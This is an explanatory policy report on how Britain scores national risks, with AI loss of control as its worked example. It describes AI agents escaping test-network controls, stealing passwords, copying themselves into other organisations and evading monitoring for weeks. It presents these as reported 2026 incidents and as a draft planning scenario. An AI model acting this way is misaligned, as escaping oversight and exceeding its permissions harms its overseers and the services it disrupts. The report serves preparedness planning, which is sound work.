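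Disease X is a precedent for AI because officials scored a threat whose cause nobody has identified, giving it a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. However, they had past pandemics to count, while an unknown AI system has no comparable series of predecessors. In 2018 the health department told Hancock that a pandemic had about a 3 per cent chance of happening in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century. That comes to about 14 per cent over five years, which is within the published range.

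### A German scenario that fitted

Unlike Britain, Germany had a scenario like Covid-19. In January 2013 the federal government sent parliament a 2012 risk analysis in which the Robert Koch Institute (the national public health institute) and other agencies described a pandemic of an invented virus called "Modi-SARS". The virus passes from wild animals to people in Asia, and travellers bring it to Germany before anyone recognises the danger. It spreads in three waves over three years, until a vaccine arrives. One patient in ten dies, at least 7.5 million people in total.

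In their scenario, the agencies assumed a virus far deadlier than the one that caused Covid-19. They were close on much else, including the type of virus, repeated waves, school closures, cancelled events and a shortage of protective equipment. They expected such a pandemic once in 100 to 1,000 years.

Little preparation seems to have followed from the analysis. When federal and state authorities updated the national pandemic plan in 2017, they still wrote it for influenza. German hospitals and surgeries ran short of masks in the spring of 2020, and the federal government did not decide to build a national reserve of medical supplies until that June. The states are largely responsible for disaster protection in Germany, and the analysis did not require any state or ministry to buy anything. Germany had fewer deaths per head than Britain in the first wave, but people usually credit early laboratory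 testing and plentiful intensive-care beds, neither of which has an obvious connection to the scenario.

Between 2008 and 2019, British officials repeatedly wrote in their risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Having a worst-case estimate did not guarantee action once the emergency had begun, either. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* quotes the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, on a later report, which found that all four UK governments knew in early 2020 that up to 80 per cent of people might catch the virus in the worst case, yet February was a "lost month".

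A fitting scenario therefore seems necessary for good preparation but far from sufficient. Somebody also has to turn it into a list of things to buy, build or practise, with money, a deadline and a person accountable for the result. A German-style study of loss of control, presented to Parliament and then filed away, would probably achieve little.

### Drafting a loss-of-control scenario

The draft below uses the moderate case, in which people eventually stop the escaped AI agents. Numbers in square brackets are placeholders. The last column shows what officials could support with evidence, what they could only assume, and what nobody can yet supply.

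| Field | Draft entry | Can officials fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | While testing a new model's hacking skills, a developer loses track of several agents, which get past the controls on the test network. | Yes: OpenAI reported similar escapes in 2026. |
| Spread | The agents steal passwords and run copies of themselves in [20] organisations before the developer notices. | The route, yes. **Nobody can yet estimate the speed or the upper limit.** |
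| Services hit | A supplier of hospital software, a payments company and several councils lose their systems. | By assumption: past outages and cyber attacks show what the losses would do, but not which services the agents would reach. |
| Duration | Serious disruption lasts [three weeks]. | **Nobody can yet fill this.** |
| What ends it | The developer and hosting companies shut down the computers involved, and investigators find no more copies. | Partly: companies can shut down machines they know about. **Nobody can yet say how to confirm that no copy remains.** |

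The pandemic scenario depends on three figures: the share of people who fall ill, the share of those who need a hospital and the share who die. For AI agents, the matching figures might be the share of organisations they can enter, the share of those that lose a service and the harm from each loss. Past outages offer some guidance on the harm. The 2026 incidents show that agents can enter other organisations' systems, but not what share of organisations they can enter.

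A pandemic without countermeasures eventually slows because the virus runs out of people it can infect, but no similar limit is known for AI agents that can keep finding new computers. If officials wrote the AI scenario without a response, as they did for influenza, they would have no basis for giving it a duration. To give it one, they would have to assume that somebody intervenes successfully, as they did for SARS. In the SARS scenario, that assumption helped to hide the possibility of a much larger outbreak.

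Assumptions about detection carry the same danger. The 2022 outbreak scenario assumes that people show symptoms before or just as they become infectious, but people with Covid-19 could spread it before they had symptoms. The equivalent assumption for AI is that monitoring reveals the agents' behaviour before they leave the developer's systems. At OpenAI, weeks passed between the first signs and the alarm, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

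Officials could reduce these problems by writing the scenario twice, once with prompt detection and a working shutdown and once with a failure of both. Comparing the two would show how much the country was relying on the response. Officials would still have to make up how long the second version lasts, and they should say so. *Building resilience* describes how the consultancy KPMG helped an insurer study cyber attacks. Its analysts used mathematical models for predictable threats and brainstorming for logical threats that had not yet happened. For severe and unpredictable threats, they looked at impact and response. Most of the AI scenario belongs in the last two groups.

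### One scenario or several

The Academy saw advantages in using several scenarios, because planners can look for measures that help in all of them and agree in advance which signs would show that one was unfolding. It also acknowledged that good scenarios take a lot of data and expert time, and that readers may assume that one is more probable than the others or that no other outcome is possible.

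Three scenarios for each of the 87 separate risks in the 2026 register would mean 261 descriptions, each with its own evidence and reviewers. If officials scored them all, the matrix would become too crowded for a reader to know which points to compare. The extra work would seldom be worth it for a danger such as river flooding, where a larger flood mostly needs more of the same response.

The government's rule is to write a separate scenario when it would need significantly different planning, which is a good compromise. The electricity system operator for Great Britain offers a model for choosing these scenarios. The Academy describes how the operator built four scenarios of future energy use by varying the speed of decarbonisation and the amount of social change.

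For loss of control, the two most useful variables may be how far the agents spread before anyone notices and how heavily the country depends on the model that would have to be switched off. If the agents have spread little and few services use the model, the government mainly needs the developer to report the problem at once. If they have spread widely, it needs investigators who can trace copies through companies, many of them abroad, that do not know they are affected. If hospitals and banks depend on the model, switching it off could cause an emergency of its own, much as lockdown did, so those services need a way to work without it. The fourth case combines wide spread with heavy dependence.

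These cases call for different preparations, so several scenarios are easier to justify for AI than for floods. Officials also have no record from which to pick the single best scenario for AI. They could score the fourth case as the benchmark, to keep AI on the matrix, and describe the other three without scores. Each of those three would need its own list of required capabilities. In 2019, officials put their warning about worse pandemics under "variations", near the foot of the influenza page, where it did not require anyone to act.

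## How likelihood is judged without a track record

After writing a scenario for loss of control, officials would have to estimate the chance that it happens, with no past emergencies to count.

### The five bands

The UK government sorts risks into five bands by their likelihood over five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones. The right-hand column shows how the government matched the bands in its 2025 register to the phrases British intelligence analysts use.

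| Score | Chance within the period | Intelligence wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

Each middle band is about five times as wide as the one below it, so an assessor can be wrong by a factor of two and often still give the right score. The top band is much cruder, since a 30 per cent chance and a 95 per cent chance both score 5. Officials defend this by saying that everything in the assessment is relatively unlikely. That is reasonable for dam failures, but a fast-growing threat could enter the top band and then become far more likely without its score changing.

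### How the period changed

Britain used to run two risk assessments. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years. The original National Security Risk Assessment extended the approach to overseas events and a 20-year period, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. The public register used the shorter period, and PreventionWeb's *UK* (2017) describes that year's edition as covering the next five years.

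Officials merged the two assessments in 2019 and sharply cut the period over which they judged likelihood, though accounts differ on how far. Roger Hargreaves told the Covid-19 Inquiry, on behalf of the Cabinet Office, that the new period was two years for every risk (*Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*, 2023). But the UK government wrote in its 2020 register that it had included risks that could plausibly happen within two years, then scored the chance of each happening in the next year. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes the scoring in the same way, so the scoring period was probably one year. The 20-year view remained only as background, in an annex of papers on future trends.

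Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected to the one-year period. Professional Security reported their concern that emerging risks unlikely to occur within a year would get too little attention. The Academy added that a short period may not leave time to build the means to respond, while a very long one makes it unclear who should act.

In the assessment behind the 2023 register, the UK government returned to judging the likelihood of non-malicious risks over five years, because it could assess them with confidence that far ahead. It judged malicious risks over two years because they can change much faster. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the longer period.

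Scores from before and after the change are hard to compare because they cover different periods. In 2020 the bands had the same percentages as today, but for a single year. Assessing hazards over five years instead of one multiplies a small likelihood by almost five, which is enough to raise most hazards by one band. For example, a hazard with a steady 0.5 per cent chance each year moved from band 2 to band 3. The period for malicious risks only increased from one year to two, so fewer of them moved.

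In the 2022 assessment, pages of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, officials reported that the likelihood of a pandemic had risen. The longer assessment period could account for the whole rise, because the health department's 2018 estimate of about 3 per cent a year falls in band 3 over one year and band 4 over five.

### Counting past events

Owners of non-malicious risks estimate likelihood from data, models and expert analysis. Data are most useful for frequent events, but the department based its estimate for pandemics on only three in the twentieth century. With so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 pandemics a century. The chance of a pandemic over five years could then be anything from 3 to 35 per cent, which covers bands 3, 4 and 5.

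The record is even less helpful for an event that has never happened. Assessors would need about 7,500 years without the event, in unchanging conditions, to put it in the lowest band by counting alone at the same level of confidence. Low scores for rare accidents therefore have to rest on a model of how the accident would happen, or on expert judgement. A few years without an AI emergency provide almost no evidence about which band loss of control belongs in.

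### Scoring attackers

The Cabinet Office divided the scoring of attacks among specialists, according to guidance that appears to date from 2016 and was released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for intent and capability, and the Centre for Cyber Assessments did the same for cyber attacks. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure usually agreed the scores for vulnerability.

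Before 2019, officials gave each attack a "plausibility" score and each hazard a percentage likelihood, but plotted both on the same axis. Since 2019 they have combined three judgements about each attack into one percentage, so they can compare attacks directly with hazards. The government has not explained in its public registers how it calculates this percentage.

Since 2023 the registers have used the intelligence phrases in the table above, which The Record describes as a way of making percentages easier to understand. The phrases are too broad to distinguish the lower bands. "Remote chance" covers scores of 1, 2 and 3, so an analyst who uses it to describe an attack could mean a 0.1 per cent chance or a 4 per cent chance, which is 40 times as large.

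The Cabinet Office warned in 2019 that its method for intelligence assessments tended to push malicious risks towards the high-likelihood side of the matrix. It was typically less confident in those scores than in its scores for hazards, because threats change quickly. An attack may therefore be rated more likely than a flood partly because of the method.

In Switzerland's 2020 national risk report, the Federal Office for Civil Protection estimated how often natural hazards and accidents would happen, but gave deliberate acts a plausibility rating and plotted them on a separate diagram. Swiss planners therefore cannot use the report to rank a terrorist attack against an earthquake by likelihood, but they also won't assume that both estimates are based on the same kind of evidence.

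### A threat with no attacker

An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes fits neither British procedure. In 2019 the Cabinet Office defined a malicious risk as one where a human individual or group has "a specific intent" to carry it out, and a non-malicious risk as one with no human intent. Taken literally, these definitions make loss of control non-malicious, so the risk's owner would assess it over the five-year period, using the methods for hazards.

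The procedure for attackers is more useful for AI. Testers can measure what an AI system can do, and security specialists can judge how well its likely targets are protected. Intent does not carry over, but officials could replace it with a measure of how often a system takes forbidden actions when it has the opportunity. Agencies that study terrorist groups have no special knowledge of this, so the evidence would have to come from AI developers and the AI Security Institute.

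Officials would still have trouble combining the estimates. Suppose they estimated how often agents escape their controls, what share of escapes reach an essential service, and how often people fail to stop them in time. If each estimate could vary by a factor of ten, their product could vary by a factor of up to 1,000, whereas bands 2 to 4 together span a factor of 125.

Some cases also fall between the two classes. A criminal might tell an AI agent to steal from a company, and the agent might then disable a hospital's network. The criminal would have intended the theft but not the emergency at the hospital. Officials would still have to choose a class, which would determine whether the period was two years or five.

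### What the period does to the score

For a risk whose yearly chance stays the same, converting between periods is simple. If the chance over five years is *p*, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/5). Take a five-year chance of 15 per cent:

1. The chance of getting through five years without the event is 85 per cent, or 0.85.
2. The fifth root of 0.85 is about 0.968, so the yearly chance is about 3.2 per cent.
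3. The chance of getting through two years is 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.937, so the two-year chance is about 6.3 per cent.

Both 15 per cent and 6.3 per cent are in band 4, so the choice of class would not affect the score. It would affect the score of a somewhat smaller risk, such as a steady 10 per cent chance over five years (band 4), which is about 4.1 per cent over two years (band 3).

The conversion fails when the risk is growing. The table compares the steady risk with one that has the same 15 per cent chance over five years but whose yearly chance doubles every year.

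| Period | Steady risk | Risk that doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Year 2 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Year 3 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Year 4 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Year 5 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| First two years | 6.3% (band 4) | 1.5% (band 3) |
| All five years | 15% (band 4) | 15% (band 4) |

Officials who class the growing risk as malicious would give it a 3, and those who class it as non-malicious would give it a 4. Converting a two-year chance into a five-year one can cause a larger error. An assessor who starts with a two-year chance of 6.3 per cent and assumes a steady rate will get 15 per cent over five years. If the yearly chance doubles each year, the five-year figure is about 53 per cent.

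The doubling is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast the risk of losing control of AI is growing. But a steady rate is hard to defend while AI systems are becoming more capable and organisations are relying on them more.

The government uses a short period for malicious threats because they change quickly. The same is true of AI, so estimates five years ahead would be very uncertain. But a two-year score would leave out most of the growth, and some preparations take longer than two years. Rolling reassessment would eventually correct the score, since the chance over years four and five in the example is about 12 per cent, which is in band 4, but planners would have lost three years by then. Officials could reduce the problem by giving AI both a two-year and a five-year figure.

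### How assessors report their doubts

In its 2016 guidance, the Cabinet Office required every risk to have a "lower range", a milder and more likely version of the emergency, and an "upper range", a more severe and less likely one. Planners could see from these that the emergency could take several forms, but not how sure assessors were about the likelihood of the main scenario.

The 2019 assessment did more to show how uncertain its estimates were. Arrows on the matrix marked the bounds of uncertainty for each risk, and risk owners also rated their confidence in their estimates. According to Hargreaves, the ratings were meant to show where better evidence would help and to stop people from making decisions with "false confidence".

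Readers who look only at a summary matrix can miss how uncertain a likelihood estimate is. The guide to the 2026 register puts digital resilience failure in the same square as low temperatures and snow. Assessors have long records of cold weather to draw on, but the likelihood range for digital resilience failure covers three bands.

Confidence ratings did little to prepare Britain for Covid-19. In an earlier assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials had "high confidence" in the entry for pandemic influenza because so much was known about it. That rating may have been fair for influenza, but it didn't reflect the possibility that the next pandemic might have another cause. Officials had low confidence in the entry for emerging diseases, which was well judged but did not lead to a larger scenario. A low rating has little use unless somebody must respond to it, for example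 by commissioning research or writing a second scenario.

Norway's civil protection directorate gives more detail about the reasons for doubt. In the 2019 edition of its crisis scenarios, it considered how much relevant data and experience existed, how well assessors understood the type of event, whether experts agreed, and how far the results would change if the assumptions did. Separating these weaknesses helps because each calls for a different remedy. Research may fill a gap in the data, while disagreement between experts may be a reason to publish both estimates.

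Loss of control would do badly on all four tests. Data are scarce, experts disagree, researchers cannot reliably predict how an advanced system will behave in a new situation, and the results would depend heavily on whether people could find and shut down every copy of an escaped agent.

### Whether to give a number at all

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has argued for many years that a probability is incomplete without an account of the knowledge behind it. Assessors base probabilities on data, models and assumptions, any of which may be wrong. One assessor may arrive at 10 per cent from a century of measurements, and another from a guess about something nobody understands. A minister who sees only the figures will treat them alike. Aven therefore wants assessors to state, alongside each probability, how strong their knowledge is, and to examine the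 assumptions that could lead to a surprise.

Some critics of the British method, including the Academy, would give likelihood a smaller role. The Academy argued that officials cannot estimate it with high confidence for every risk. A proposal submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) would have used likelihood only to check at the start that a risk was plausible. In written evidence published by the UK Parliament, another critic argued that the NSRA neglected risks whose likelihood was hard to estimate, and that Britain had therefore prepared for influenza but not for other new diseases.

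Planners can fairly reply that people tend to ignore risks without scores. A department with a limited budget needs some way to compare an AI emergency with a flood, and a risk missing from the matrix is easy to postpone. Refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement either, because ministers who spend nothing on a threat are acting as if its likelihood were low.

The register's history only partly supports this reply. Emerging infectious diseases had a score before Covid-19, and Britain was still badly prepared for the pandemic. A risk can also have an entry without a published score. The 2017 register discussed antimicrobial resistance and major fires, but officials did not plot them on the matrix until 2020. In 2025 they kept the entry for a malicious drone incident but removed its matrix. Officials could likewise include loss of control without publishing a score while they gather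 evidence.

The Academy still saw a use for likelihood where historical data are good or where a country cannot quickly expand its capacity to respond. The second condition seems to apply to AI. Investigators who can trace escaped AI agents through thousands of computers take years to train, so a government has to decide how many it needs well before an emergency. Even a rough estimate of how likely such an emergency is would help it make that decision.

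A single score could still mislead. Suppose half of an expert panel put the chance of an AI emergency at 0.1 per cent and the other half at 20 per cent. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, in band 4. The geometric mean, another common way to combine such estimates, is about 1.4 per cent, in band 3. Neither is close to any expert's estimate, and the score depends on which average is used, which readers of the matrix never see.

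The most defensible entry for loss of control would show a likelihood range spanning several bands, mark the strength of knowledge as weak, and give the reasons. Surveys of specialists could supply the range. Officials could still plot a central point for comparison, provided that the risk owner had to follow up a weak rating by saying what evidence would narrow the range and who would collect it.

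## How impact is scored, and why the largest disasters look alike

A risk's height on the matrix depends on its impact score. Officials can often judge impact more confidently than likelihood, because they have already fixed the details of the scenario they are scoring. But the top category on the scale has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills everybody.

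### Seven kinds of harm

The UK government's 2025 register lists seven dimensions of impact. Human welfare covers deaths, injuries, illness and the number of people who need evacuation or shelter. Essential services include healthcare, energy, schools and banking. Officials also consider economic damage, environmental harm, strain on security bodies such as the police and armed forces, changes in public behaviour (including outrage), and international effects such as damaged relations with other countries. They score each dimension from 0 to 5 based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the seven scores into one.

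The government has published the bands for three of its measures as examples.

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up the impact scale means about five times as many deaths or ten times the cost, so officials can put a rail accident and a pandemic on the same chart. The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.

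The overall impact score depends on how officials combine the seven scores. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, thought that averaging them produced a meaningless number, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report on how Britain plans for emergencies. Suppose the failure of a widely used AI system scores 5 for essential services, 3 for the economy and 1 for everything else. The average is just under 2, a "limited" impact. If officials use the highest score instead, the impact is 5, or "catastrophic".

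In the guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences", which sounds closer to the second method. The government does not appear to have published a formula, so officials may have changed the calculation or only how they describe it.

Impact scores can also change abruptly. In 2025 officials scored the impact of losing drinking water at 1, the lowest score. In 2026 they raised it to 5 because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services. The water network can't have changed much in eighteen months, so the earlier score was probably a serious underestimate. Officials could be just as wrong about what would happen if hospitals and banks lost an AI system they rely on.

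Officials mainly count harm within Britain, even when a disaster starts abroad. This may be why "nuclear miscalculation" between countries that are not British allies scored only 4 for impact in both editions. In 2026, that score put it below the loss of drinking water.

### Where the scale stops

The top band for deaths has no upper limit. The last column below shows what some disasters would score if the scale continued in steps of five.

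| Disaster | Deaths in the UK | Published scale | Extended scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the top band | 1,001 | 5 | 5 |
| Covid-19 | More than 200,000 | 5 | 8 |
| Current pandemic scenario | 840,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Death of the whole population | 69 million | 5 | 11 |

The ceiling also explains why the two disease entries in the 2019 assessment were only two steps apart on impact, even though one involved 4,100 times as many deaths as the other.

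On the 2026 matrix, six risks have an impact of 5, and two of them, a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, share a square. The water risk scores a 5 because of its effect on services, so the two may be closer in overall harm than their death tolls suggest. But the matrix does not show that the pandemic could kill 840,000 people.

Two risks in the same square in the middle of the matrix can differ in expected deaths by a factor of about 25, because likelihood and deaths can each vary by a factor of five within the square. In the pandemic's square, two risks can differ by a factor of more than 4,000. The lowest expected deaths there would come from a 5 per cent chance of killing 1,001 people, and the highest from the pandemic scenario at a 25 per cent chance.

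The economic scale has the same ceiling. Even the least costly loss-of-control scenario that Stix and colleagues priced falls in the top band, so their scenarios that end in human extinction cannot score any higher.

### A rare catastrophe against a likelier disaster

Consider two invented risks. The first has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone in Britain, the lowest likelihood that the disclosed British rules would generally have admitted. The second has a 15 per cent chance over five years of killing 1,000 people. Their expected tolls, meaning the average number of deaths a year over a very long time, are simple to work out:

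1. For the catastrophe, 69 million deaths × 0.00001 = 690 deaths a year.
2. For the smaller disaster, a 15 per cent chance over five years is about 3.2 per cent a year, and 1,000 deaths × 0.032 = 32 deaths a year.

The catastrophe therefore has about 22 times the expected toll. If officials scored both on deaths alone, it would sit in the top left corner of the matrix, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. The other would sit near the top right, with 4 for each. (One more death would raise its impact to 5.)

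A planner who looks for the most serious risks towards the top right of the matrix will pick the smaller disaster. Each step on either axis multiplies the risk by about five, so adding the two scores gives a rough measure of expected deaths. The smaller disaster totals 8 and the catastrophe 6, which implies that the smaller disaster has about 25 times the expected deaths, when the true ratio is almost exactly the reverse.

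The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, which partly offsets the error. The catastrophe has about a 0.005 per cent chance of happening over five years, but it shares a band with risks up to 40 times as likely. However, its death toll is 69,000 times the smallest death toll in the top impact band, so the matrix understates its harm far more than it overstates its likelihood.

Expected loss is a useful check on the matrix but a poor basis for decisions on its own. The figure of 690 deaths a year is a long-run average for an event that is very unlikely in any given century but would kill everyone if it happened. Nobody would be left to rebuild, and no later generations would be born, so many people would consider it far worse than 69,000 separate disasters that each killed 1,000. The calculation also leaves out injuries, lost services and political damage.

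The expected toll is also very sensitive to the likelihood, which for such an event is largely guesswork. If the true chance is ten times lower, the toll falls to 69. A large expected loss does not show that spending would reduce it. A government might save more lives by spending on a smaller risk that it knows how to prevent.

### What the critics found

The best-known technical criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox showed that a typical matrix can reliably rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, especially when the most harmful events are also the least likely.

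A risk grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In a simple grid, likelihood and harm are each scored from 0 to 1, and each scale is split at 0.5. A risk in the lower half of both scales is rated "low", and a risk in the upper half of just one is rated "medium". A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a harm of 0.65 is therefore medium, with an expected loss (likelihood times harm) of 0.065. A risk at 0.375 on both scales is low, although its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as large. If every risk lies on the line between these two, so that likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, and following the ratings would be worse than choosing at random.

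Britain's matrix has 25 squares and regular steps, so it avoids the worst of this in the middle. The problem remains at the edges, where the bands are open-ended. The rarest and most destructive events fall in the corner where two of these bands meet.

British officials knew by 2012 that scores for likelihood and damage were not enough to describe an extreme risk. The Government Office for Science published the Blackett review of high-impact, low-probability risks in January of that year. The review describes a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn that uses nine indicators. Besides likelihood and damage, they include how uncertain the estimates are, how far the harm spreads, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how long it takes to appear.

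Renn sorts risks into six classes named after Greek myths, according to how governments need to manage them. "Cyclops" risks, such as some floods and earthquakes, have a high impact but a very uncertain likelihood. For "Pandora's box" risks, both impact and likelihood are uncertain, and the damage would be widespread, lasting and irreversible. A loss-of-control emergency that people eventually contain looks like a Cyclops, while one that nobody can stop belongs in Pandora's box. Both could score 5 for impact on the British matrix, but Renn would manage the second mainly through precaution, because nobody could repair the damage.

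In 2021, a House of Lords committee made the fullest criticism of the British assessment, after hearing 85 witnesses and reading a restricted version of it. It concluded that the process was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks, that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and that the matrix might give ministers "a false sense of confidence". Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, warned that people focus on likelihood and forget that some very rare events would be too harmful to ignore. Sam Hilton reached a similar view in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, after interviews with twelve civil servants.

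The committee also heard evidence that assessors can underestimate impact by considering only the first failure. Jim Hall, an Oxford engineer, described research in which 40 per cent of simulated failures in the electricity system caused other infrastructure to fail. An assessor who counted only flooded homes would miss most of the people affected by a flood, because only 15 per cent of homes in England were at risk of flooding but 60 per cent depended on infrastructure that was.

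The committee wanted to keep the matrix and add a second one plotting impact against vulnerability, much like the Academy's idea of plotting impact against preparedness. It also asked for a short list of very high-consequence risks that need specialised plans, and for a 15-year assessment of unlikely and chronic risks. The short list would have helped most with the ceiling on impact scores, because officials would have had to decide which of the risks scoring 5 were severe enough to include.

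In 2023 two New Zealand researchers, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, showed that risks with vastly different expected losses can cluster on a matrix, so that the worst appear level with common, minor events. The five national assessments they examined also appeared to include few, if any, global catastrophes or threats of human extinction, and a separate study of nine assessments found the same.

There is a case for assessing these threats even without concern for future generations. Boyd and Wilson counted only harm to people alive at the time and applied substantial discount rates, which reduce the weight of later harm. They still found that the omitted risks mattered far more than their absence from the registers would suggest. Their estimates of likelihood are as open to dispute as anyone else's.

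### What changed, and what did not

In March 2022, ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report and rejected only two recommendations, neither about scoring. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) also defends using the same method for malicious and non-malicious risks. In January 2023, a minister went further in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), saying that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations in whole or in part.

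Officials afterwards adopted the five-year period for non-malicious risks, rolling reassessment, fuller publication and linked scenarios, though the Academy's review and the pandemic had also given them reasons to make these changes.

The top of the impact scale changed little. In the 2025 register, the highest band for deaths still began just above 1,000. The 2026 matrix still plots impact against likelihood, with no accompanying public chart for vulnerability. The registers also group risks by theme, such as terrorism or cyber, rather than by Renn's classes. The government may keep a short list of extreme risks in its classified papers, but it does not appear to have published one.

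In *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, another House of Lords committee looked at the wider system and complained that most resilience plans still dealt with one emergency at a time, when several might strike together or set each other off. The register included linked scenarios, but the committee evidently did not think planning had caught up.

### The case for a ceiling

Officials can defend the ceiling by citing the matrix's purpose, which the Cabinet Office says is to compare risks and "inform contingency planning". The country has a limited number of ambulances, hospital beds and trained responders. Once an emergency has overwhelmed them all, a county planner would do nothing different if the score were higher. The register was never meant to rank all possible government spending, and a minister deciding how much to invest in preventing nuclear war should not use it.

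Planners also have more than the scores to work from. Officials take the largest plausible scale and duration of each common consequence from the scenarios and turn them into planning assumptions. Someone preparing for mass deaths can therefore use the pandemic scenario's figure of 840,000, even though the matrix shows only a 5.

This is a good answer for people who read the scenarios, but less convincing for ministers and others who mainly see the matrix. In the 2026 guide, the government tells practitioners that its consistent scoring allows them to compare threats accurately and "prioritise their actions". It also lists the most significant risks "based on likelihood and impact". The list includes low temperatures and snow, with an impact of 4, but not a civil nuclear accident, which had an impact of 5 in 2025. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had cautioned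 the Lords committee against reading across the matrix to decide how much attention a risk deserves.

The defence also holds only if there are survivors to respond. A threat that would kill everyone can only be prevented, so a register that leads mainly to response plans is of little use against it, and adding a band at the top of the scale would not change that. This is the best argument for assessing catastrophes separately.

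### America's separate assessment

The United States has required such an assessment by law since 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must arrange a joint study of global catastrophic and existential risks that could arise within 30 years, and repeat it every ten years. A global catastrophic risk is one that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation across the world, and an existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction.

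These definitions remove the British ceiling by starting at a level of harm far above 1,000 deaths and by separating extinction from other catastrophes. The 30-year horizon is six times as long as the longest period in the British register.

The law also links the assessment to emergency planning by requiring FEMA to plan for catastrophic incidents in an annex to the federal government's operational plans, including a strategy for protecting civilians. PolicyRisk, a website that explains legislation, describes this as a legal basis for spending on pandemic preparedness even when there is no outbreak. The law does not guarantee a budget, but it does require planning, whereas the German pandemic analysis of 2012 obliged nobody to act.

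The first assessment appeared in 2024. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. They examined six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war and AI. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the following decade.

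The researchers had to assess AI differently from the other risks, by reasoning from what the systems could do, how they fail and how quickly they might improve. Astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth, and geologists can date old eruptions, so both can estimate how often the worst events happen. The history of pandemics and wars is also a guide, though an imperfect one.

Van Abel and colleagues also considered how AI might contribute to the other disasters: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of governments, economies and infrastructure. They then considered a danger specific to AI, in which people throughout the world lose power over their own future. This outcome is close to the most extreme form of loss of control and has no equivalent among the British entries.

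Listing AI both as a hazard and as a contributor to other hazards captures more of the danger than a single entry would, but it makes the hazards hard to add up or compare. If AI helps someone create a deadly virus, the deaths could count under pandemics or under AI. An assessor who counts them under both will overstate the total, and one who assumes the other chapter covers them may miss them. Asteroids and volcanoes rarely raise this problem because they do not make other hazards more likely in the same way.

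The ten-year interval suits asteroids much better than AI. RAND's researchers finished their work two years before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and the law does not require another assessment until the 2030s. The department could update the AI chapter sooner, as British officials now do with entries in their register.

A country that used both kinds of assessment would also have to decide where one ends and the other begins. An AI emergency that killed 5,000 people in Britain would be at the top of the register's scale but far too small to count as a global catastrophe. If the register described only a contained incident and the catastrophe assessment described only the end of human control, everything in between could go unexamined, as the gap between Britain's two disease entries did before Covid-19.

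## Sudden emergencies and long-term risks: how the UK split its assessment

Since 2023, UK officials have assessed emergencies and long-term risks in separate processes. They have put AI mostly in the long-term process.

### Where the line falls

In the guide to the 2026 register, the UK government defines an acute risk as a discrete event, limited in time, that needs a sudden emergency response. A major fire is an example. A chronic risk wears down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government's examples are AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

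The UK government separates chronic risks from acute ones by how quickly they develop and how it responds to them, not by the amount of harm. In its 2025 register, it wrote that chronic risks generally take longer to develop, "but not always". It tends to deal with them by changing policy or the way services operate, whereas an acute risk may call for an emergency response.

Antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve until drugs no longer work on them, counts as chronic on this test. It contributes to many deaths every year, and extra ambulances would do little about it. Reducing it requires doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics, hospitals to control infection better, and companies to develop new drugs. Yet some of the worst harm could come in an emergency, because a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics failed against the bacterial infections that often follow a viral one.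 The UKHSA calls resistance a key driver of how several other health risks will affect the country over the next five years. Pandemic planners therefore need to know about it, even though it is no longer in the register.

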